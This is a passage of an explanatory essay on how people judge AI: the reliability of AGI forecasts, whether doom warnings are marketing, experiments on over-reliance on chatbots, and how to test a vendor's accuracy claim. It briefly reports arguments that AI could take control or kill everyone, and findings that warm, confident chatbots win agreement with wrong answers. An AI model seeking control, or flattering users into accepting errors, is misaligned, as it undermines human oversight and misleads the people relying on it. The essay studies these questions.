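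The weak part of Legg's forecast is its definition of the event. He defines Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can, and in January 2028 two honest judges might disagree about whether one exists. He could avoid the dispute by naming the tests and the judges now. Hassabis has proposed an unusually clear test, whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. But a forecast of "two to three years" has no probability to score. Miller's prophecy had a date and a clearer event than either forecast, so everyone could tell it had failed.

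### Are warnings about AI a form of advertising?

Many of the executives who predict AGI also warn that it could be extremely dangerous, and critics suspect a sales pitch. They often call this "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, introduced in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines it as criticism of a technology that both depends on and feeds the hype about it. Vinsel was mainly complaining about critics who believe a company's boasts and then worry about them. Such criticism can do real damage. For example, some critics of software marketed as able to read people's emotions have concentrated on mass manipulation, and so have assumed that the software works. A law based on that concern might not help a job applicant whom the software rejects because it doesn't work.

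Companies can gain from such warnings. *The Psychology of AI Doom* says a product that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot", which may interest investors. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) says the warnings give executives influence over regulation and let them call for rules on hypothetical future systems while the systems they already sell escape regulation. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

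*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, but Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention to possible future catastrophes. He notes that the European Commission's 2021 list of AI risks didn't mention the collapse of society. By September 2023, the Commission's president was repeating the executives' warning and, seconds later, praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. He doubts that anyone planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks the executives saw that the story worked.

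The order of events fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which ChatGPT's release in late 2022 worried people who hadn't thought much about AI before. Legislators were negotiating the EU's AI Act at the time, and the final version placed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. If the warnings were meant to keep regulators away from the leading companies, they partly backfired.

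Even if Kayser-Bril is right about the motive, the danger could be real, just as burglars are real even though alarm companies profit from the fear of them. If an executive would give the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, the warning isn't evidence either way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make this reply in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?* They ask readers to judge the argument about the machines without considering the executives' schemes.

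They have a book to sell, but people gave similar warnings long before there was an AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their …*, a post on LessWrong, lists people who made sacrifices to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up millions of dollars of OpenAI shares to be free to criticise the company, and Hinton left Google before he began warning the public. The post also argues that if talk of doom sold products, every AI company would use it, and Meta doesn't. This argument is less convincing, since rival companies often advertise differently.

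Personal sacrifice is evidence that people are sincere, but not that they are right. Laughead lost his job over his belief in Dorothy Martin's prediction of a flood, which never came. The sacrifices made by people who warn about AI do, however, rule out the claim that warnings about AI are nothing but advertising.

### Calling it a religion

Some critics call belief in AGI, or fear of it, a faith. *Are you feeling it?* compares it to a conspiracy theory, which needs a scheme flexible enough to survive when things don't go as planned, hidden truths that lead to a better future, and a hope of salvation.

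The charge of flexibility is worth making because people can check it by comparing a forecaster's old definition of AGI with the new one and seeing whether he mentions the dates that have passed. A forecaster who learns something should change his forecast, so moving a date isn't suspicious in itself. The Millerites moved their date because it had passed, whereas Hassabis recently moved his closer before any deadline had passed. Todd published a list of his own failed forecasts, which prophets seldom do, although Miller did admit his error.

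A forecast can promise salvation or the end of the world and still be correct. Hydrologists predict floods, as Martin did, but they have measurements of rainfall and rivers. AI forecasters have test scores that anyone can follow from month to month, whereas Miller could not check in 1840 whether he was on track. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes a critic who accused people worried about AI of belonging to a cult and trying to create a new religion, and dismisses this as an attack on their character. That seems right, because critics could make the accusation just as easily whether or not the danger was real. There are better arguments for scepticism, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that critics have made them mostly in the media and that hardly any scholars have developed them rigorously.

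Predictions of human extinction are like prophecies of the end of the world in that nobody would be left to record that they came true. Any such forecast that people survive to score will therefore look like a false alarm. Forecasters can still show whether they understand AI by publishing forecasts about next year's models, with probabilities.

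## What brings trust into line with reliability

Nobody can score a forecast about AI until its date arrives, but people can check many of a chatbot's answers right away. Often they don't, or they miss the mistake when they do. Researchers have tried to help by changing the answers, the way people use them, and the conditions people work in. A good remedy makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, and takes less time than the mistakes would waste. Few remedies have clearly done this, and some that reduce over-reliance would probably lower accuracy if the AI were good.

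### Changing the answer

A chatbot can admit doubt, and how it words that doubt strongly affects how often people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". All three figures are multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from about 25 judgments, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be luck.

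Researchers from Princeton and Microsoft tested the effect of hedges in an AI's answers on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Most of them also saw the AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw plain answers got 64% of the questions right. When some of the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but it seems", people got 73% right, about the same as people who had no AI (74%). An impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but" helped less, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

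The AI in this experiment sometimes hedged even when it wasn't likely to be wrong. In the first-person group, hedging was associated with a fall in people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, and a rise from 43.6% to 52.0% when it was wrong. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, the net effect is higher accuracy. But if the same effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging at random would lower overall accuracy by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points on the right answers and raise it by only 0.1 × 8.4 ≈ 0.8 points on the wrong ones. Hedges therefore need to be attached to the doubtful answers, as in the cases Steyvers and colleagues selected, where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Microsoft recommends first-person hedges to designers, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them on a product's actual users.

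Tone also affects trust. Yazan and colleagues found that when a chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if it was warm and friendly than if it was neutral. A plainer manner takes no extra effort to read, though some users will miss the friendliness.

Links to sources can help people check a chatbot's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot that was right half the time. When it gave an answer without an explanation, adding three links cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. With the links, people spent about 30 seconds longer on wrong answers and 11 seconds longer on right ones. When the chatbot also explained its answers, as most real chatbots do, the links had less effect, cutting agreement with wrong answers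 from 83% to 77%.

More than half of the participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened one got the question right only 37% of the time, even though the linked pages were usually accurate. People who were offered links and ignored them got it right 24% of the time. Careful people may open more links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. When the chatbot gave a bare wrong answer, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a 7-point scale.

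Three of the chatbot's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong explanations that were consistent. The contradictions occurred only on certain questions, so differences between questions may explain part of the gap. Developers could give users a similar warning by running a question several times and showing any disagreement between the answers, but the 70% agreement rate suggests that many users would overlook it.

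Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other changes to AI advice. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars of beans to count. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made half of the LSAT advice wrong. One version of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another highlighted in red the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third gave the reasoning for an answer but left out the answer itself, so people had to work it out.

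The first two columns below give the LSAT results when a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how often people would choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's, depending on how often the AI is right in such disagreements.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Right choices if the AI is right 50% of the time | Right choices if the AI is right 90% of the time |
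|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

A designer who looked only at over-reliance would choose the unstated answer, but it does worse than plain advice once the AI is right in 90% of disagreements. The drops in how often people followed right advice weren't statistically significant, so the last two versions may do less harm than the table suggests. Both took longer to read, and on the bean jars the unstated answer nearly doubled the ratio of time people spent on the advice to time they spent on their own estimate.

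The reminder seems to be the best option and takes almost no effort to add, but it made no clear difference to the bean estimates. Participants also saw it only four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore a warning that never changes, and ChatGPT has long displayed one.

### Changing how people use it

Some designs add steps that make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions, an idea borrowed from medicine and aviation, where a checklist interrupts a routine. In 2021, Harvard researchers tested several, such as having people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants looked at a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it.

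When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it with an explanation and 48% of the time if they went through a forcing step. But across all the meals, people chose the best replacement 33% of the time with a forcing step and 35% with an explanation, a difference that wasn't significant. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the forcing steps than other people did, and participants found the versions with these steps more complex.

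Newer tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the review, some people had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

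People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted faulty drafts significantly less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Yet according to the paper's abstract, the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate reviews than no questions. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. The experiment doesn't give companies good grounds for adopting either set of questions.

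Extra effort can even make people less careful if they spend it on something other than the answer. Many chatbots now ask clarifying questions before they reply. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of these questions on 180 people making everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. The chatbot might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend an option that matched that preference but missed the deadline.

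People who had answered such questions felt better understood. They spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the task the chatbot had asked about. A psychic's client makes a similar error when she hears her own details repeated and concludes that the rest of the reading is right. Before the experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI.

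Access to other sources doesn't solve the problem either. Yazan and colleagues let people look up anything and recorded the pages they visited. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitude to chatbots, not on the answer, and some checked everything while others checked nothing. Those who consulted a second AI tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. But the experiment probably makes a second AI look more useful than it would normally be. The researchers had planted the first chatbot's mistakes, so another chatbot was not especially likely to repeat them. In ordinary use, two models may well make the same mistake.

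Training could teach people which answers to check. In the same experiment, people who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, though they may have differed in other ways. Training isn't enough by itself, since the doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of it still did worse when GPT-4o's advice contained errors.

A general warning about hallucinations may have little effect on some people and too much on others. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a large one. After seeing the survey's example of a hallucination, one person began to doubt every answer AI had ever given them, which is an overreaction to one mistake. About 11% adjusted their trust to the stakes. One of them trusted ChatGPT fully when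 a mistake didn't matter and "70-80%" when the answer had to be right. It makes sense to check more when the stakes are higher, but the stakes don't change how often ChatGPT is right. These are also self-reports, which can differ greatly from behaviour, as they did for the students and pilots in the automation experiments.

### Feedback and cheap checks

People can't learn how reliable a tool is if they never find out when it was wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's poor record made students more careful only if they had learned the correct answers. Shaw and Nave got a similar improvement by combining feedback with payment for right answers, which gave people a reason to check. An office that rewards its reviewers for speed discourages them from checking.

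Few jobs provide such feedback naturally, but an organisation can create it by planting known errors among the AI's outputs and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. The organisation has to spend time preparing the errors and make sure it removes them all, but it learns how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

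Making AI answers easier to check also helps. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that an explanation can reduce over-reliance by making a check more worthwhile. These findings may explain why the long, fluent explanations in earlier experiments did so little. For example, a paragraph arguing that a student will pass a course doesn't give the reader a quick way to find out whether he will.

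Whether people catch an error may depend a lot on how they have to check for it. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, 21 people evaluated several recommendations. Six noticed that one recommendation broke a requirement stated in the task, but only one person noticed that another recommendation contradicted its source, which they would have had to open and read. The sample was very small, and 15 of the 21 missed even the error that was easier to check.

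Users can often ask for an answer in a form that is easier to check, such as a spreadsheet with its formulas instead of just a total, or a quotation with a page number instead of a summary. A programmer can write the tests before asking for the code. Lean, the language used for the Riemann proof, takes this furthest, because a computer does the checking and human fatigue doesn't affect it. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem it checked is the one they wanted.

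### When a human check adds errors

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested whether a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, as companies often assume. Their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

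Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between options. They looked more promising when the task was to create something, though few of the experiments covered such tasks.

The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them tested older and narrower systems than today's chatbots. Later results with stronger models look similar. On the LSAT questions used by Bo and colleagues, people alone got 36% right, the AI got 50% (a level the researchers set), and people with the AI's advice got 46%. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. In the trial with 50 doctors described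 earlier, the language model alone also did much better than the doctors who had access to it. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, so people using AI will probably do worse than the AI alone more often unless they get better at deciding when to overrule it.

The earlier example of the careful user showed how doubt can lower a score. The same arithmetic gives a limit on how many right answers a reviewer can afford to spoil. Let a be the AI's accuracy, f the share of its mistakes that the reviewer finds and fixes, and r the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. The review raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils:

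$$(1-a)\,f>a\,r\qquad\text{or}\qquad r<\frac{f(1-a)}{a}$$

Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of an AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she can change up to 15% of its right answers to wrong ones without adding more mistakes than she fixes. That limit falls to about 3% if the AI is right 95% of the time, and to 1.2% at 98%. A reviewer who spoils one right answer in 50 would therefore make a 98% accurate tool's results worse. But if a missed mistake does ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the limit for that tool rises to about 12%, so having a person check a very accurate tool can still make sense when its mistakes are dangerous.

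Reviewing a tool's results may distort a person's view of the tool. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate, and trusted it less, than people who only marked its results right or wrong. Participants thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. The researchers didn't find this bias in a more subjective task, choosing the words that best identified a text's topic. In that task, people thought the system was improving when it wasn't. Managers shouldn't judge a tool's accuracy by the impressions of the staff who correct it.

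An organisation can limit the damage by letting reviewers overrule the AI only when they can point to a specific error, such as a date that contradicts the patient's record, and by sending their other doubts to a second person. It can also give the AI the cases it handles better and people the rest, but to do this it needs to know how accurate the AI and the staff are on each kind of case.

### Testing a vendor's claim on 50 cases

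A buyer can learn a lot about a tool's accuracy from a small test. Suppose a seller advertises 98% accuracy for a tool that sends customers' complaints to the right department. A company considering it should test the tool on 50 complaints drawn at random from its own recent files, because a seller's demonstration is likely to use cases that suit the product, and staff who choose cases by hand may pick the memorable ones.

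Two experienced employees should then agree on the right department for each complaint before anyone runs the tool. If they saw its answers first, a plausible wrong answer might persuade them. They should also decide in advance how to treat complaints that could reasonably go to either of two departments, because knowing the results could bias that decision for or against the tool.

Anyone can mark the tool's answers against a fixed list of right ones. If the tool writes replies to the complaints instead, someone has to judge their quality. The company should then mix the tool's replies with replies written by staff, put them all in the same format, and hide from the judges which are which. The tests of Mesmer's fluid and the horse Hans also worked because the testers hid a key fact.

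Suppose the tool gets 41 of the 50 right, or 82%. The sample may have been unusually hard or easy, so the company needs a range for the tool's accuracy on all its complaints. A standard choice is the 95% Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share the tool got right (0.82), n is the number of cases (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 0.797 ± 0.105, or about 69% to 90%. A tool that was 98% accurate on these complaints would score 82% or lower less than once in a million tests. The seller's claim isn't credible for this company's work, though it may be true of the cases the seller used to test the tool, as Workado's figure was.

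The same formula shows what other results would mean:

| Right answers | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 41 of 50 | 69% to 90% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| 490 of 500 | 96% to 99% |

A test of fifty cases can show that a claimed accuracy is badly inflated, but it is too small to confirm that the claim is true. A system that gets all fifty right could still have a true accuracy of 93%, and so make more than three times as many mistakes as the seller admits.

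A tool that performs worse than advertised may still be worth buying. The company should have some staff sort the same 50 complaints without seeing the agreed answers. If they get only 30 right, a tool that gets 41 would be a clear improvement, and rejecting it because the seller exaggerated would be under-reliance. If staff will review the tool's decisions, the company should also test them working with it, since they may catch many of its mistakes, miss most of them or add new ones.

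Such a small test provides very little information about rare, serious mistakes. If the tool sends 1 in 1,000 complaints about dangerous products to the wrong department, a random sample of 50 such complaints would contain no mistakes 95% of the time. By the 3/n rule used earlier for hospital summaries, finding no mistakes in 50 cases shows only that the rate is probably below 6%. The company should test complaints about dangerous products separately, using many more of them than a random sample of all complaints would include.

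The result also applies only to the version the company tested. OpenAI's April 2025 update changed how GPT-4o behaved within days, and a seller whose product runs on another company's model may not control when that model changes. The company can rerun its 50 cases after each update. It shouldn't give them to the seller, who could adjust the product to do well on those complaints. It will need to add new cases from time to time, because customers will start complaining about products that didn't exist when it drew the first sample.
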